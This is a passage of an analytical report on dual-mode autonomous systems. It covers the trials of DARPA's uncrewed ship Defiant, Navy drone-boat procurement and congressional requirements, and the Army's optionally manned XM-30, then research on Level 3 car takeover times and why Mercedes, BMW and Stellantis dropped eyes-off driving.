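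The trials so far have been much shorter. Defiant reached the Pacific on 4 September 2025 and sailed more than 1,100 nautical miles from Washington State to Port Hueneme, California, arriving on 8 September. There it docked and undocked by itself several times, reached nearly 20 knots in a straight line, and took on water through a fuel hose with nobody aboard. It then covered another 1,000 nautical miles and returned to Long Beach at the end of September.

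Defiant stayed in Long Beach for much of the winter of 2025–26 while engineers made several changes "to improve reliability and robustness". It was back on the water in February 2026, and in late March it was going through acceptance trials of new navigation and machinery-control software. DARPA has not said in its log what the engineers changed or whether anything had broken. Such changes are normal for the first ship of a new type, but they fit the agency's view of where the difficulty lies. A few weeks of sailing cannot show that the ship would last a year.

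Optionally crewed ships also helped to prepare Defiant, which was supposed to make them unnecessary. In a test that DARPA reported in December 2024, Ranger carried a copy of Defiant's refuelling gear and Mariner acted as the tanker. The hose connected without help from anyone aboard Ranger, though the system still relies on people aboard the tanker. Sikorsky's purpose-built U-Hawk similarly benefited from an earlier dual-mode aircraft.

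### What Congress asked for

In 2025, the Navy merged its plans for medium and large uncrewed vessels into one programme, the Modular Attack Surface Craft (MASC). These ships would carry weapons and sensors in standard shipping containers. *Lawmakers want a more open and competitive solicitation process for new MUSV* (Shepherd, 2025) reports that the Navy first meant to convert seven commercial offshore support vessels. Such vessels normally have crew quarters, so the conversions would probably have resembled Ranger more than Defiant. The Senate Armed Services Committee objected that the plan did not match the Navy's long-term goals.

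The House Armed Services Committee proposed that the Navy be required to certify, before construction began, that the design was for "the primary purpose of autonomous operation". A ship with a few bunks could have passed that test. House and Senate negotiators then agreed on a stricter version, released in December 2025. It barred the Navy from signing a contract to build the first batch, known as Block 0, until the Navy Secretary certified that the ships would be "purpose-built unmanned vessels engineered to operate without human support systems". The certificate also had to rule out operational requirements meant for crewed ships. Defense-Aerospace's *Congress Wants Navy Drone Ships Built With No Crew Option* interprets this as targeting designs that keep human support features even if the ship will mostly sail without anyone aboard.

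President Trump signed the defence bill later that month as Public Law 119-60, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The wording quoted here comes from the negotiators' text, but the enacted clause should read the same because Congress normally passes such a compromise without further amendment.

A companion clause required any contract to build the Navy's medium or large uncrewed vessels to include a demonstration in which key systems ran for 720 hours, or 30 days, without any maintenance or repair. The Navy could not accept a ship until the demonstration had succeeded. Congress already had a rule about demonstrating these ships' propulsion and electrical systems, and the House wanted to change it so that more companies could take part, according to Seapower Magazine's *HASC marks national defense authorization bill*.

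Suppose, for illustration, that a fault needing human hands occurs at random, on average once every ten days. A ship then has a 61% chance of avoiding such a fault on a five-day trip, but only a 5% chance on a 30-day trip. In the pG > C model, p is the share of runs that need a human, so it is 39% for the short trip and 95% for the long one. A crew that can fix most faults is therefore far more valuable on the long trip.

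For an even chance of running 30 days without a fault, a ship would have to average about 43 days between faults. A ship with that average would have less than one chance in 4,000 of running a year without one, which is why Defiant needs spare capacity as well as good parts. The shipbuilder spends part of what it saves on bunks on extra generators, better components and longer tests. How much of the saving is left depends on mission length, and neither DARPA nor the Navy has published the figure.

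### From a single programme to an open marketplace

The Navy cancelled MASC in March 2026, before buying any ships, and replaced it with a "marketplace" for medium unmanned surface vessels. Companies would bring nearly ready designs, and the Navy would test them at sea. Rebecca Gassler, the official in charge, said that industry had made significant investments which MASC was failing to use, according to DefenseScoop's *Navy creating new marketplace for maritime drones*. In *Maritime Unmanned Surface Vessels*, their written testimony to the Senate the following month, Gassler and Trinque (2026) also argued that traditional prototyping was too slow for the fleet's urgent needs.

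Some companies were angry. David Jochum, head of Tridentis Advanced Maritime Vehicles, complained that investors had put hundreds of millions of dollars into MASC and that "we won't get a single USV from it", according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Navy Cancels and Reboots its $2.1 Billion Drone Boat Rapid Procurement Program*. At a 2026 Senate Armed Services Committee hearing, a senator said the industry was seriously concerned that the Navy was changing direction again.

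None of the official reasons for the cancellation involved crews, but the cancellation left the purpose-built clause with little to apply to. The clause names "Modular Attack Surface Craft Block 0", and the Navy is no longer buying anything of that name. Read literally, the clause does not cover the marketplace. Inside Unmanned Systems found the main requirements largely unchanged, so the new ships could be seen as MASC under another label, but a restriction on contracts for a named programme would be hard to apply to them.

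The conditions on funding may be a firmer constraint. A separate law of July 2025 provided $2.1 billion for "purpose-built medium unmanned surface vessels", as quoted by DARPA, and Gassler confirmed that the marketplace would draw on funds from that law. The phrase is more open to interpretation than the MASC clause because it does not mention human support systems. A shipbuilder could argue that a vessel with two emergency bunks was still purpose-built. The 720-hour clause is not tied to MASC, so it appears to cover the new ships too.

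### Seven designs and their sea tests

In May 2026, the Navy chose seven companies for the tests: Sea Machines, Leidos, Saronic Technologies, Galliano Marine Services, PacMar Technologies, Birdon and the shipbuilder HII (U.S. Navy, 2026). Serco, which built Defiant, was not among them. The Navy wanted vessels that could travel 2,500 nautical miles at 25 knots, according to The Maritime Executive's *Prototype Warfare* (2026). Defiant had only come close to 20 knots, so it would have had difficulty meeting that requirement.

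It is unclear how many of the seven designs could carry a crew. The requirements listed by Inside Unmanned Systems cover range, payload, refuelling and collision avoidance, and neither include nor rule out crew quarters. Saronic's Marauder is "designed from the keel up for autonomous operations", according to MarineLink's *U.S. Navy Selects Saronic for Sea Testing of MUSV Marketplace Program* (2026). That makes a full set of living quarters unlikely, but the vessel could still have a place for a technician during trials. Leidos had earlier built Seahawk, one of the Navy's existing medium vessels. DARPA wrote in 2025 that Defiant would be the Navy's first medium vessel to be solely autonomous instead of "hybrid manned-unmanned". This implies that Seahawk is a hybrid, but Leidos's entry in the marketplace may not be.

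The Navy planned six days of tests for each company. Two were for perceiving other vessels, three for avoiding collisions and handling safety problems, and one for a long-endurance mission. At the end of September 2026, the Navy ordered ten vessels each from Galliano, HII and Saronic at an average of $40 million per vessel, a total of about $1.2 billion. Leidos, PacMar and Sea Machines completed the tests and will receive $15 million each under their earlier agreements, according to Naval Today's *US Navy plans 30 new medium unmanned surface vessels* (2026). Ceder (2026), in *US Navy taps 3 firms to build MUSVs for around $40M*, reports that Birdon also finished testing, but Naval Today's summary of the Navy's announcement doesn't mention Birdon.

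Saronic said that Marauder went through more than 140 scenarios in eight days of round-the-clock operation without a failure. Some required it to detect and follow other vessels without radar. The company used the same vessel throughout, according to Schuler (2026) in *Saronic Wins Navy Production Contract for 180-Foot Autonomous Surface Vessel*. The result is therefore evidence about the ship as well as its software.

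HII's test provides less evidence about how a ship would perform, because the company seems to have tested its control system on a substitute boat. The system completed a 420-nautical-mile mission in 28 hours, an average of 15 knots, during 13 days of testing in the Gulf of Mexico. That distance is about a sixth of the range the Navy wants. A photograph in Seapower Magazine's *HII Wins U.S. Navy Contract for 10 ROMULUS USVs* (2026) shows the company's new vessel, ROMULUS, still under construction, and the Navy had expected some companies to test their software on "surrogate boats".

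Passing these tests is good evidence that the software can follow the international rules for avoiding collisions, but weaker evidence that the ships can do without a mechanic. Saronic's eight days (192 hours) are just over a quarter of the 720 hours, and HII's long mission was 4% of them. If the 720-hour clause applies, the real test of reliability will have to take place before the Navy accepts the first ships, which are due by the end of September 2027.

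The Navy may also buy from other companies. It invited proposals for a second phase on 23 September, and in October a court ordered it to reconsider its decision to exclude Saildrone, another contender.

### The Army's XM-30

By contrast, the purpose of the Army's next infantry fighting vehicle, the XM-30, is to carry people. It will replace the M-2 Bradley, an armoured vehicle that has taken soldiers into battle since 1981. Until June 2023, the XM-30 was called the Optionally Manned Fighting Vehicle. "Optionally manned" meant that soldiers could control it remotely with no crew inside, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Army's XM-30 Mechanized Infantry Combat Vehicle* (2026).

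A ship like Ranger has crew quarters so that people can come along if necessary, but the XM-30 needs seats and armour for soldiers on most of its missions. The Army would have to pay for those even without remote control, so the extra cost of having both modes comes from the radios, cameras and electronic controls. Similarly, the uncrewed option on a bomber with a cockpit mainly required communications equipment. The Army has not published a separate price for the XM-30's remote-control equipment.

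An empty XM-30 would still be a poor robot in some ways. It would carry armour around empty seats, and the enemy could destroy an expensive troop carrier on a job that a smaller machine might have done. But an army that already has the vehicle on the battlefield may prefer using it to bringing a second type. For instance, a commander could send it ahead empty over ground that might be mined, then put the soldiers back in.

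Remote control is a supervised mode in the terms used for the other cases, because a person is still driving. The Army's option changes where that person sits. The XM-30 would become a fully dual-mode system only if it could also drive or fight with nobody at the controls.

The XM-30 is still a prototype. The Army received the first Wolf, built by General Dynamics Land Systems, in late August 2026, and American Rheinmetall's rival Lynx followed on 1 September. The 1st Cavalry Division at Fort Hood, Texas, was due to receive two platoons of XM-30s by the end of the year and to use them at a desert training centre until March 2027. Soldiers are to be "shooting, moving and communicating" there, and the published plan does not mention remote operation.

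The Army's commitment to the present design is also in doubt. In February 2026, its leaders declined to sign the document that would have moved the programme into full development, to leave room for a major reworking. The programme now continues as a rapid prototyping effort, and the Army expects to choose one of the two companies in late spring or June 2027. It has requested $547 million for 19 more prototypes in fiscal 2027. Two earlier attempts to replace the Bradley were cancelled.

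### Who watches an uncrewed ship

The Navy plans to keep people in charge of its uncrewed ships. It has formed special squadrons to run them, and sailors from one squadron took part in Defiant's trials. Seahawk joined the operational fleet in April 2026 and was due to deploy with an aircraft carrier's escort group, according to SOFX's *US Navy names seven contractors for at sea MUSV prototype testing*. Gassler and Trinque told the Senate that crewed ships would keep command of uncrewed ones in the hardest combat conditions. They were also considering having contractors operate the vessels.

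One operator may have to oversee several ships. The features the Navy wants from the marketplace include control stations that can each handle more than one vessel, ships that report the condition of their own machinery, and an emergency stop for operators who are not on board. According to Inside Unmanned Systems, none of the three is strictly required.

Writers on naval law distinguish a human "in the loop", who operates the ship remotely, from one "on the loop", who monitors it and can veto its decisions (CIMSEC, *Unmanned Maritime Systems and Warships*). Both roles depend on a radio link, yet the marketplace requires ships that can operate without radio emissions to avoid detection. The Navy would also like them to carry out planned five-day missions without communication. A House proposal for fiscal 2027 would make the Navy certify that its drone boats can work when communications fail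 or satellite navigation is unavailable (Defense One, 2026).

On an ordinary day, a squadron ashore or sailors on a nearby crewed ship oversee an uncrewed ship, and repairs wait until it reaches port. On a silent mission, people choose the route and task beforehand, but nobody can see what the ship is doing or press the emergency stop until it makes contact again.

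## Experiments on handing a car back to its driver

A Level 3 car hands control back to its driver at motorway speed, whereas the aircraft and ships in the earlier cases mostly change modes between trips, when a crew boards or stays behind. The driver may be reading or watching a film when the car signals for a takeover, and then has to start driving again within seconds. Researchers have run well over a hundred experiments on this handover, so there is much more evidence than for helicopters or ships.

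The main international rules for such cars are in *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023). The original version, in force since January 2021 according to the United Nations treaty record, limited the cars to 60 km/h. The amended version allows up to 130 km/h if the car can change lanes by itself to reach a safer place to stop. It applies only to roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate the two directions of traffic. Broader rules for fully autonomous driving systems followed in June 2026, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026).

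### The steps of a handover

A handover begins when the car detects that it will soon be unable to drive itself. The reason may be known in advance, such as a motorway exit, or unexpected, such as roadworks, bad weather, missing lane markings or a load that has fallen off a lorry. The car then alerts the driver with a visual signal, plus a sound, a vibration or both. Any film or game on the car's own screens must stop at once. Within four seconds, the alert must become more insistent and include a signal the driver can feel.

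In *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) describe the stages a driver goes through to take back control: noticing the alert, making sense of the situation, choosing a response, getting hands and feet back to the controls, and steering or braking.

The car keeps driving while it waits for the driver to respond, though it may slow down. If the driver doesn't respond, the car stops itself, but it must wait at least ten seconds after the first alert before it begins to stop, so the driver ordinarily has at least that long to respond. The car then turns on its hazard lights and aims to brake at no more than 4 m/s², which is firm but well short of an emergency stop.

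The ten seconds do not apply in every case. For an exit or another event known in advance, the car must alert the driver early enough that it could still stop before reaching it. After a severe failure, the car may begin to stop immediately, which can leave the driver with much less than ten seconds. If a collision is imminent, the car has to brake or swerve by itself, even during a handover.

### Inside a simulator experiment

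In a typical experiment, about 20 people take turns in a driving simulator. The simulated car drives itself along a motorway while the participant reads, watches a video or types on a phone. Then something blocks the lane, often a pair of crashed cars, and an alarm goes off. The simulator records when the participant first steers or brakes. Many researchers define the moment of takeover as when the participant turns the steering wheel by 2 degrees or presses the brake pedal 10% of the way down.

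Some experiments also record when the driver looks up and when a hand reaches the wheel. To judge the quality of the takeover, researchers can measure how hard the driver braked or swerved, how much the car wandered in its lane and how close it came to a collision. They may also ask drivers how demanding or comfortable the takeover was.

*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles on these handovers and gives detailed results for several experiments. In one, Körber and colleagues (2016) gave drivers seven seconds to take over at 120 km/h and varied how heavy the traffic was. Young drivers with no other task took 2.58 seconds on average in light traffic and 3.52 seconds in heavy traffic. Older drivers were about as fast, and a phone conversation changed the averages by less than 0.4 seconds.

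In many simulator experiments, the car hits the obstacle unless the driver acts. A car that complies with Regulation 157 must itself try to avoid the collision. Crash rates in these experiments are therefore a poor estimate of how often approved Level 3 cars would crash, though the experiments still show how people respond when they have to take over.

### What changes the takeover time

Zhang and colleagues combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The studies reported 520 average takeover times, one for each group of drivers under each set of conditions. The mean of these averages was 2.72 seconds, with a standard deviation of 1.45 seconds and a range from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Individual drivers varied more, because averaging removes the differences within each group. The longest average came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown, so it is weak evidence of how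 fast those drivers could have taken over.

The most useful results come from comparisons within a single experiment, because other conditions stayed the same.

| Comparison | Average change in takeover time |
|---|---|
| Long time budget instead of a short one | +1.35 s |
| Using a handheld device | +1.33 s |
| Looking at a hands-free task instead of having no task | +0.29 s |
| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 s |
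| An alert instead of none | −0.58 s |
| Sound instead of a visual-only alert (few studies) | −1.41 s |
| Vibration instead of a visual-only alert (few studies) | −1.41 s |

The large effect of a handheld device is consistent with separate work by some of the same researchers, which found that moving the arms back to the controls can take longer than noticing and understanding the alert. Zhang and colleagues recommend banning handheld tasks wherever a takeover could be urgent, and suggest a mounted display instead. Regulation 157 requires entertainment on the car's own screens to stop when the alert begins, but this rule doesn't affect a phone in the driver's hand.

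The effect of practice matters for any system that people rarely have to run themselves. Drivers took over a second faster the second time, and 92 of the 129 studies tested the same people under more than one condition. Many of the published averages therefore include takeovers by people who had done one a few minutes earlier, whereas an owner who has not had to take over in months is closer to a first-timer.

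Drivers took over faster when the situation was more urgent, averaging 2.25 seconds in the most urgent conditions and 3.95 seconds in the least urgent. Age made no clear difference, perhaps because older drivers make up for slower reactions by taking over promptly even when they don't have to.

A later meta-analysis by Marios Sekadakis and George Yannis produced partly different results. It covered 51 studies, according to NRSO, the road safety observatory at the National Technical University of Athens. Sekadakis gives the resulting formula in *Safety Assessment and Behaviour Modelling of Take-Over Dynamics in Automated Driving*. A longer time budget again slows drivers, but only a little, with each additional second adding 0.11 seconds to the average takeover time. A head-up display, which projects information into the driver's view of the road, shortens that time by 0.93 seconds.

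But in this formula, urgent situations add 2.3 seconds, and heavier traffic makes drivers faster. Zhang and colleagues found the opposite on both points, and Körber's experiment also found that heavier traffic made drivers slower. The results on urgency may conflict because the formula accounts for the time budget separately, so "urgent" may mostly reflect how difficult the situation was. In the formula, alerts also save 4.1 seconds, which is more than the average takeover time in the earlier data. Effects that large probably come partly from other differences between the studies, so comparisons within single experiments are the better guide.

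### Why more time gives slower but better takeovers

Drivers who take over more slowly when given a longer time budget are not necessarily less alert. Zhang and colleagues distinguish between how fast people can take over and how fast they want to. With time to spare, drivers check the mirrors and adjust their position before they act. They also use only part of the extra time, as Wu and colleagues (2024) show in an experiment with four time budgets at 60 km/h. Liang and colleagues report the average takeover times from that experiment.

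| Time budget | Average takeover time | Time left |
|---|---|---|
| 3 s | 2.07 s | 0.93 s |
| 7 s | 2.98 s | 4.02 s |
| 11 s | 3.47 s | 7.53 s |
| 15 s | 3.08 s | 11.92 s |

When the time budget rose from three to seven seconds, drivers took 0.91 seconds longer to take over but had 3.09 more seconds left to slow down or change lanes. With the three-second budget, the average driver had less than a second left, and a slower driver would have had no time at all.

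The meta-analysis of 51 studies also linked shorter takeover times to harder braking and swerving, more wandering in the lane and a moderate increase in crashes. An urgent situation makes drivers act fast and also requires a harder manoeuvre, so the link doesn't mean that being quick makes people drive badly.

Experiments have often given drivers seven seconds to take over, but Gold and colleagues (2013) found that drivers had low awareness of the situation with that much time. Liang and colleagues calculate that, in the experiments they tabulate, drivers took over in an average of 2.65 seconds and the recommended times left an average of six seconds after that. The total of about 8.7 seconds is somewhat below the ten seconds in Regulation 157. However, the individual recommendations ranged from 5 to 15 seconds, partly because the researchers had different aims.

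A time budget can also be too long. Liang and colleagues propose an inverted U, in which takeovers improve as the budget grows and then slowly get worse. Drivers may treat a very early request as a false alarm, and an unnecessarily long handover wastes time. The curve is a hypothesis with no values attached, and the point where it turns down probably depends on the driver. In one experiment, elderly participants preferred a budget of 45 seconds to one of 15.

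Giving drivers more time to take over may not remove the risk from handovers in traffic. Sekadakis used drivers' measured behaviour in a computer simulation of a 50 km stretch of the motorway between Athens and Thessaloniki. Handovers reduced the time separating vehicles from a possible collision, however long drivers had to take over. The reductions were concentrated where a lane closed or automated driving had to end, and merging traffic made them worse.

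### Distances at 95 km/h

At 95 km/h, a car travels 26.4 metres a second. In the mean takeover time of 2.72 seconds, it covers about 72 metres.

In an experiment by Melcher and colleagues (2015), drivers had ten seconds to take over at 100 km/h. They took between 1.4 and 6.7 seconds, with a median of 3.5, so 6.7 seconds is a realistic figure for a slow driver. At 95 km/h, a car travels 177 metres in that time. If drivers had been given seven seconds, the slowest would have had 0.3 seconds, or 8 metres, left, though the shorter limit might have prompted a faster response.

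The car covers 264 metres in ten seconds. If it then brakes at 4 m/s², it needs another 6.6 seconds and 87 metres to stop. A car whose driver never responds therefore travels about 351 metres after the first alert if it doesn't slow down earlier. To stop before a motorway exit without braking harder, it would have to alert the driver at least that far ahead.

The car steers itself throughout this distance, so a driver who is slow to take over is not necessarily in danger. The distance becomes dangerous when the car has already met something it can't handle.

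### The slow tail

The slowest drivers matter most, but a few of them barely change the average time drivers take to regain control. If 99 drivers took 2.6 seconds and one took 15, the average would be 2.72 seconds. An alert that made the 99 half a second faster but didn't help the last driver would lower the average to 2.23 seconds. That looks like a substantial improvement, but the last driver would still miss a ten-second deadline.

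Real takeover times have a long tail of this kind. Most drivers take a few seconds, but a minority take far longer. Li and colleagues (2018) found that older drivers who had been reading took 4.33 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.84. If their times followed a symmetrical bell curve, about one in 1,000 drivers would take more than ten seconds. If the times followed a log-normal curve, a common shape for data with a long upper tail, about one in 80 would. These drivers were under little time pressure and might have been faster with a strict limit, so the calculation only illustrates how much the tail can matter.

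Zhang and colleagues found that takeover times varied more in groups with longer average times, with a correlation of 0.82, so the average gives some indication of how slow the slowest drivers are. But they warn that accidents may come from extremely rare cases, such as a sleeping driver, and that their data cannot show how likely a crash is or what time budget would be safe. Researchers also usually leave people who never responded out of the average, because they have no takeover time to include, so the published figure omits the worst failures.

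### Taking the wheel and understanding the road

Drivers may start steering before they understand what is going on. Two studies cited by Liang and colleagues found that drivers get their hands back to the controls in about the same time whatever the situation, possibly because the movement is partly a reflex. Understanding the traffic takes longer when there is more of it. In an earlier version of their review, Liang and colleagues call it "rush control" when time runs out before the driver has understood the scene. The driver may then be controlling the car while still out of the loop.

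Judging an interface by takeover time alone can be misleading, because a slower takeover can be a better one. Sekadakis tested an interface that combined visual, sound and touch signals with eye-tracking and feedback that adapted to the driver. Compared with a basic interface, it made drivers notice the request sooner but take longer to complete the takeover. They were also less distracted and came close to a collision less often.

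Drivers who take longer to resume control are not always more careful. Sekadakis found three styles of driving after a takeover. One group was slow and gentle, another was quick and fairly smooth, and a third took an intermediate time but braked abruptly. Measuring only takeover time would miss the third group's abrupt braking.

The control a driver uses to take over also affects the quality of the takeover. Karimi, Barbin and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative safety analysis of take-over control mechanisms of conditionally automated vehicles*, found that drivers in unsafe situations took over fastest with the pedals. In ordinary situations, taking over with the steering wheel was slower and led to worse driving. The best control for an emergency may therefore not be the best one to study in a calm handover, and averaging results from the two situations could hide the difference.

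Regulation 157 is meant to prevent a careless touch from ending automated driving. If a driver takes hold of the wheel after an alert, the car has to confirm that they are paying attention before it switches off the system. It can do so by checking that they are looking at the road or mirrors, or that their head movements are directed towards driving. A driver can also override the system by steering, but the force needed must depend partly on whether they are attentive. Pressing the brake without holding the wheel slows the car and starts a handover, but doesn't end automated driving.

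These checks rule out a driver who grabs the wheel while still looking at a phone, but not one who is looking at the road and hasn't yet noticed a motorcycle in the next lane.

### Simulators and real roads

Only five of the 129 studies that Zhang and colleagues combined used a real car. A simulator lets researchers stage a crash safely, but participants know they can't get hurt, which may make them slower to respond. Martens and Zhang (2020) point out in *Transition from automated to manual driving* that participants also know they are in an experiment. Someone who expects a test is likely to respond faster. Zhang and colleagues found that drivers who could anticipate the request to take over did so about half a second sooner, although this estimate is based on few studies.

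The realism of the simulator may also affect the results. *Takeover performance evaluation using driving simulation* (Soares, Lobo and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 36 papers and found faster takeovers and fewer crashes in simpler set-ups. Zhang and colleagues, with a larger set of studies, found no significant effect of simulator quality on takeover time, but they did not examine crashes.

Results from real cars don't clearly show how long drivers need to take over. Favarò and colleagues (2019) examined 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers, and Liang and colleagues calculate an average time of 1.14 seconds from their data, less than half the average in the 129 studies. But manufacturers' trials generally use trained drivers who are watching the road, so their times are a poor guide to how quickly an owner watching a film would respond. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), also cited by Liang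 and colleagues, suggest that seven seconds may be too short for most drivers in real takeovers.

Drivers in experiments have practised taking over and expect to be asked, which makes them look better than they would be on the road, but the lack of real danger may make them look worse. The number of seconds drivers need to take back control is therefore uncertain. The direction of the main effects is more reliable, because a simulator is unlikely to reverse the disadvantage of holding a phone or of getting a warning light with no sound.

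### Alerts, monitoring and automatic stops

Carmakers can reply that none of this makes Level 3 unsafe, because design can compensate for slow drivers. There is good evidence that better alerts help. In Zhang and colleagues' comparisons, drivers took over 1.41 seconds sooner with either a sound or a vibration alert than with a purely visual one, and the interface that Sekadakis tested reduced both near-collisions and distraction. But once an alert has a sound or vibration, the gains from refining it seem small. Signals that showed the location of the hazard had almost no effect on takeover time. Zhang and colleagues recommend putting more effort into driver training and longer-range sensors.

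Driver monitoring deals with some of the drivers who would be slowest to respond before an alert is necessary. In a handful of studies, drivers who had their eyes closed took 1.19 seconds longer to take over than alert drivers without another task. Under Regulation 157, the car has to request a takeover if the driver leaves the seat for more than a second or unbuckles the seat belt. It must also confirm that the driver is available through at least two signs in the last 30 seconds, such as blinking, deliberate movement or use of the controls.

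Such monitoring takes time to detect that a driver is unavailable. A driver might fall asleep just after passing the checks and count as available for another 30 seconds. The car could then warn the driver for 15 seconds before requesting a takeover, and would wait at least ten more before beginning to stop. In those 55 seconds, a car at 95 km/h travels 1.45 km. This delay does little harm if the car can handle the road, and manufacturers may set stricter checks. If the car reaches its limits during the delay, it requests a takeover at once and begins its stop as usual.

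The automatic stop is the strongest part of the reply, because a driver who needs 15 seconds to take over may end up in a stationary car instead of a crash. But the regulation only specifies what the car must do, and the experiments on takeover times don't measure how well such stops work in real traffic. A car that can't reach the hard shoulder may stop in its lane, where other drivers have to avoid it.

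The stop is also least dependable after a severe failure of the car or its automated driving system. Under the regulation, the car may then be unable to meet all the requirements, but it should still aim for a safe handover. The driver is most valuable in these failures, but may have the least warning and will almost certainly have had no practice at handling them. Bainbridge's argument about plant operators also applies to these drivers, who have much less time to respond.

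Safe handovers therefore require the car to do much of what a driverless car does. It must keep driving for at least ten seconds after asking for help, avoid collisions during that time and then find a place to stop. On every trip, it must also carry a steering wheel, pedals, alerts and sensors that watch the driver. A purpose-built driverless car would need these driving abilities but could leave out most of the equipment. The takeover experiments did not estimate the cost of either the abilities or the equipment.

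### Who oversees the drive

While a Level 3 car is driving itself, the person in the driver's seat doesn't have to oversee it, but the car checks that they are awake, seated and belted. The car issues a request when the driver needs to take over, and the driver can also take control at any other time. If the driver doesn't respond to a request, an automated procedure selects where to stop without needing a person's approval.

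## Why carmakers withdrew eyes-off driving

Mercedes-Benz and BMW both sold cars that let the driver stop watching the road, and both left the feature out of the new versions of their flagship saloons in 2026. Stellantis, the maker of Jeep and Peugeot cars, shelved a similar system in 2025 without selling it. All three were Level 3 systems, which the industry often calls "eyes-off".

### What drivers were buying

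Mercedes introduced Drive Pilot in Germany in 2022 as an option on the S-Class and the electric EQS. While it was on, the driver could legally watch television, read a newspaper or work, according to Mercedes-Benz's *Approved* (2024). BMW followed in March 2024 with Personal Pilot L3 for the 7 Series. The company expected drivers to email, make phone calls and watch videos while the system drove in slow traffic on the way to work, according to BMW Group's *Level 3 highly automated driving available in the new BMW 7 Series*.

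| System and market | Top speed | Roads | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive Pilot, Germany | 60 km/h at first, 95 km/h from early 2025 | Whole Autobahn network (13,191 km) at the higher speed | From €5,950 |
| Drive Pilot, US | 40 mph (64 km/h) | Some highways in California and Nevada | $2,500 a year, plus the hardware |
| Personal Pilot L3, Germany | 60 km/h | Motorways with separated carriageways | €6,000 |

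Other conditions further limited when and where drivers could use these systems. In the US, Drive Pilot needed daylight, good weather and readable lane markings, according to Dnistran's *The Only 'Eyes-Off' Driving System For Personal Cars In America Is Dead*. BMW's system worked in the dark, but not in construction zones, at toll plazas, in rain or in wintry weather below 3°C, according to BMWBlog.

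The pG > C model can show how this affected the feature's value if the roles are swapped. The driver is there anyway, so the eyes-off mode is now the option, and p is the share of driving time in which it works. Suppose a commuter spends 20 minutes of each working day in slow, dry motorway traffic. That adds up to 293 hours over four years of ownership, at 220 working days a year, so a €6,000 option costs about €20 per hour freed. If rain, cold, roadworks and faster traffic leave only five usable minutes a day, the cost rises to about €82 per hour. The commuter's figures are invented, but they show how quickly narrow operating conditions can make the option poor value.

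### The reasons the companies gave

In January 2026, news came out that the revised S-Class would not have Drive Pilot. Mercedes spokesman Tobias Mueller said that the company did not want to offer a system with little benefit to customers, and that a more useful one would follow in two or three years. Mercedes also cited middling demand and high production costs, according to a Verge report quoted by Slashdot. The company told WardsAuto that it had also reassessed regulation in the United States, because certifying a Level 3 car there is complex and must be done state by state.

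BMW gave a similar explanation. In February it cited limited customer benefit and a lack of demand, according to heise's *Autonomous Driving*. In March its head of research and development, Joachim Post, said demand was still too low for BMW to make a profit. He added that the company would return to higher levels of automation once it had a workable business model.

Stellantis's official and unofficial explanations for shelving its eyes-off system differ. In February 2025 the company called the system ready for deployment and a key pillar of its strategy. Six months later it blamed "limited market demand" and said the technology was still available. But three people familiar with the matter told Reuters that Stellantis had shelved the programme because of high costs, technological challenges and doubts about consumer appetite (BNN Bloomberg, *Stellantis shelves Level 3 driver-assistance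 program as it downscales software ambitions*, 2025). The company has an obvious motive to blame the market before its own engineering, though the three sources were anonymous and "technological challenges" is vague.

None of these explanations mentions crashes or drivers who failed to take over. But TechInsights' *BMW's L3 Retreat* (2026) argues that BMW's account is too simple and that the handover problem "was managed rather than solved". The takeover experiments make that plausible, but it is an analyst's judgement, not a measurement of BMW's customers.

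### Which costs come from having two modes

If the power steering fails in a Level 2 car, the driver is supposed to be watching and can respond. A Level 3 car has to handle the failure itself until the driver is back in control, so Mercedes gave Drive Pilot cars duplicate electrical, steering and braking systems. According to WardsAuto, Mercedes would mainly have to add redundant steering, braking and power to its current Level 2 cars to reach Level 3.

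Drive Pilot also used more than 35 sensors, including lidar, which measures distances with laser light. Mercedes considered lidar essential for Level 3. The company's newer Level 2 cars have up to 27 cameras, radar units and ultrasonic sensors in total, according to Mercedes-Benz's *MB.DRIVE* (2026). BMW had to alter the 7 Series grille to fit the extra sensors.

The owner carries the backup brakes and sensors on every trip, even when the eyes-off mode never comes on. A driverless taxi needs such equipment too, so a car would need it even without a human-driven mode, but having two modes leaves it mostly idle. A taxi can earn money with it all day, whereas a private saloon uses it to the full only in the minutes when the speed, road and weather are all suitable.

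According to S&P Global, the manufacturer is liable while a car drives itself at Level 3 or above, and the driver remains responsible at Level 2. A driverless service is therefore liable too, but the maker of a Level 3 car accepts liability for a process that ends with a customer taking the wheel, and it can't control how tired or practised that customer is.

Only the handover cost comes entirely from combining the two modes. A Level 2 driver is supposed to watch the road the whole time, and a driverless taxi has no driver to hand over to. Only the maker of a Level 3 car has to show that ordinary customers can stop watching a film and take over in time. S&P Global lists extensive validation among the costs of Level 3 but gives no figure for the handover's share.

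The narrow conditions are harder to classify. Carmakers could sell a system that couldn't handle rain or roadworks because a driver was there to take over, whereas a driverless taxi company could hardly sell rides that end at roadworks. But the limits also made the system unattractive. According to S&P Global, the systems switched off so often that they failed to meet customers' expectations.

### Causes that have little to do with two modes

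Eyes-off driving was legal in only some countries, which kept the market small. The UN rules for Level 3 now allow speeds up to 130 km/h, but each country has to bring them into national law. S&P Global names only Croatia, the Czech Republic and Germany as examples of countries that have. A separate UN regulation makes it easier to sell advanced Level 2 systems widely, because the driver stays responsible.

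In Germany, however, Mercedes and BMW kept their systems well below the legal speed limit. When Mercedes announced a top speed of 95 km/h in December 2024, the law already allowed Level 3 systems to drive at up to 130 km/h, which the company hoped to reach by the end of the decade. BMW stayed at 60 km/h. The lower speeds must come from engineering, cost or the makers' caution.

Dnistran reports that Mercedes also ended its lidar contract with the American company Luminar in 2024 because Luminar had not met the requirements, and Luminar later went bankrupt. Losing this supplier would have made Drive Pilot harder to continue, although Mercedes did not give it as a reason.

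Weak demand is the cause all three companies cite, but it isn't independent of the other causes. An expensive option that works only in slow traffic on dry motorways would sell badly even if every handover went perfectly.

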